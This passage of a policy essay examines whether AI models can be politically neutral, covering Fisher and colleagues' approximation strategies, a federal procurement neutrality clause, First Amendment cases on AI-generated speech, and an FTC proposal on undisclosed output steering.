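Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) state their position in their title, *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It*. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom neutrality between two sides means helping or hindering both equally. But what counts as equal depends on the starting point. If a model gives a fringe party as much space as a major one, it treats them equally in one sense but helps the fringe party in another. Saying nothing usually helps whoever is already ahead. There are also technical obstacles, because training text contains views and the people who train a model have their own.

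Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should try to approximate neutrality, and describe eight ways to do so at three levels. In a single answer, a model can refuse, avoid taking a position, present the reasonable views, or take a side and say so. Across a whole system, developers can treat everyone the same, have the model reflect each user's views to the same degree, or document its leanings. And a society can have many models with different leanings, so that none dominates.

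That AI can be approximately neutral is a better answer to critics of the American rule than it may seem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden administration adviser, told NOTUS that "There is no such thing as unbiased AI". No court or newspaper is perfectly neutral either, but people still reasonably ask judges not to favour their friends. The contract clause is harder to defend, because the ways of approximating neutrality conflict with each other. A model that reflects each user's views can't also treat everyone the same, and a vendor who could lose a contract needs to know which approach the government wants.

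All of them also have problems when the facts favour one side. For example, the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports the conclusion that human activity has caused most of the global warming since 1950, but American voters are divided by party on the question. A model that refuses to answer withholds a well-established fact, and one that gives "natural cycles" equal space misleads the user. A model that presents only the reasonable views will say that humans caused most of the warming, and will therefore score lower on a paired test that rewards equal support for both answers.

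Taken literally, the Energy Department's clause puts the vendor in the same position. If a user asks whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, answering "yes" disadvantages a viewpoint, which the clause forbids. But the clause also requires truth-seeking, which allows no other answer. The sensible reading is that accuracy comes first on questions of fact and neutrality applies to other questions. The model should say that human activity is the main cause, then give the arguments for and against a carbon tax without choosing between them. If the user wants a debate speech blaming natural cycles, the model can write it as a draft made at the user's request, perhaps with a separate note on the evidence.

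That solution requires someone to decide which factual questions are settled. This is easy for the cause of global warming but much harder for the effect of minimum wages on employment, where economists disagree and each party favours different studies. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that opposed GSA's June draft with three other groups, objected that there was no explanation of how to measure terms such as "historical accuracy". An administration that could also choose the test questions would have considerable power over which facts counted as disputed.

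### Whether generated text is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government more when it regulates AI systems than when it buys them. An agency that buys a writing tool can specify what it wants, much as it can tell a printer what to put in a leaflet, but it has less freedom to control what the supplier says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving federal money to adopt a policy against prostitution, because the rule reached beyond the programme the government was paying for. A neutrality clause that covers only the government's copy of a model is therefore easier to defend than one that covers every copy.

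For laws that apply to everyone, much depends on whose speech a generated text is. If a person uses AI to express something, it is fairly clearly that person's speech. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content, after the maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris sued. The judge did not treat the use of software to make the video as a reason to deny it protection as speech.

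The law is less clear on text that a chatbot writes in its own voice. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision.

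Companies can also point to *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression. The majority wrote that it was not the government's job to "un-bias" what it thinks biased. Choosing principles for a model and training it to follow them looks similar to a platform's editorial choices, and a behaviour specification would be good evidence that a company chose those principles deliberately. But the Court was discussing human editorial rules for posts that people had written. Justice Barrett, in a separate opinion, doubted that the same protection would apply if a company left the editorial judgments to an AI system.

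The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that the First Amendment protects some uses of AI models as speech or editorial activity, but not others. This distinction fits the cases better than a single rule for all output, because an essay that a user commissions and publishes has a much stronger claim to protection than a model's score for a loan application.

### The federal case against state rules

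The ACLU was commenting on a proposal that would affect private chatbots much more directly than the purchasing rules do. In December 2025, Trump signed another order, Executive Order 14365, telling the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when state laws requiring changes to a model's truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

The FTC published its proposed answer on July 1, 2026. Its argument runs as follows:

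1. Companies have led consumers to expect the most accurate and useful answers their systems can give.
2. A company that deliberately steers answers towards some other goal, without telling users, breaks that expectation.
3. This is probably deceptive, even if the company did it to comply with a state law.

Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC doesn't count hallucinations, which are false statements caused by a model's technical limits, as deliberate steering. The FTC's main example of a state law is Colorado's AI Act. According to the National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026), the original version told companies to avoid output that might affect groups unequally, and the revised version makes them liable for some discriminatory results of their customers' use. The FTC thinks this gives companies a reason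 to put equity ahead of accuracy without disclosing it.

The proposal would not forbid steering that a company discloses, but it would require far more disclosure than most companies provide now. The National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering* (2026) reports that a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the notice would have to "clearly and conspicuously dispel the notion" that the system is designed to give the best possible answer. The FTC's examples of steering include avoiding controversial topics, so a company whose assistant avoids questions about abortion without saying so might also need a prominent notice.

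The FTC's proposal has some merit, since a firm that advertises a neutral assistant while secretly training it to favour one party has misled its customers. But the FTC would have to decide which answer was accurate before it could say that steering had distorted the assistant's answer. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". This objection is strongest for disputed history and politics, and weakest where a company has broken a specific, checkable promise.

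The FTC has not finalized its statement. It took comments until July 31, and Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) still described the statement as a proposal in September. Even a final version would not bind companies by itself, since it would only announce how the FTC interprets existing law. To override a state's rule in practice, the federal government would probably have to persuade a court that the rule forces companies to deceive people. The state could reply that its law lets companies tell users what they changed.
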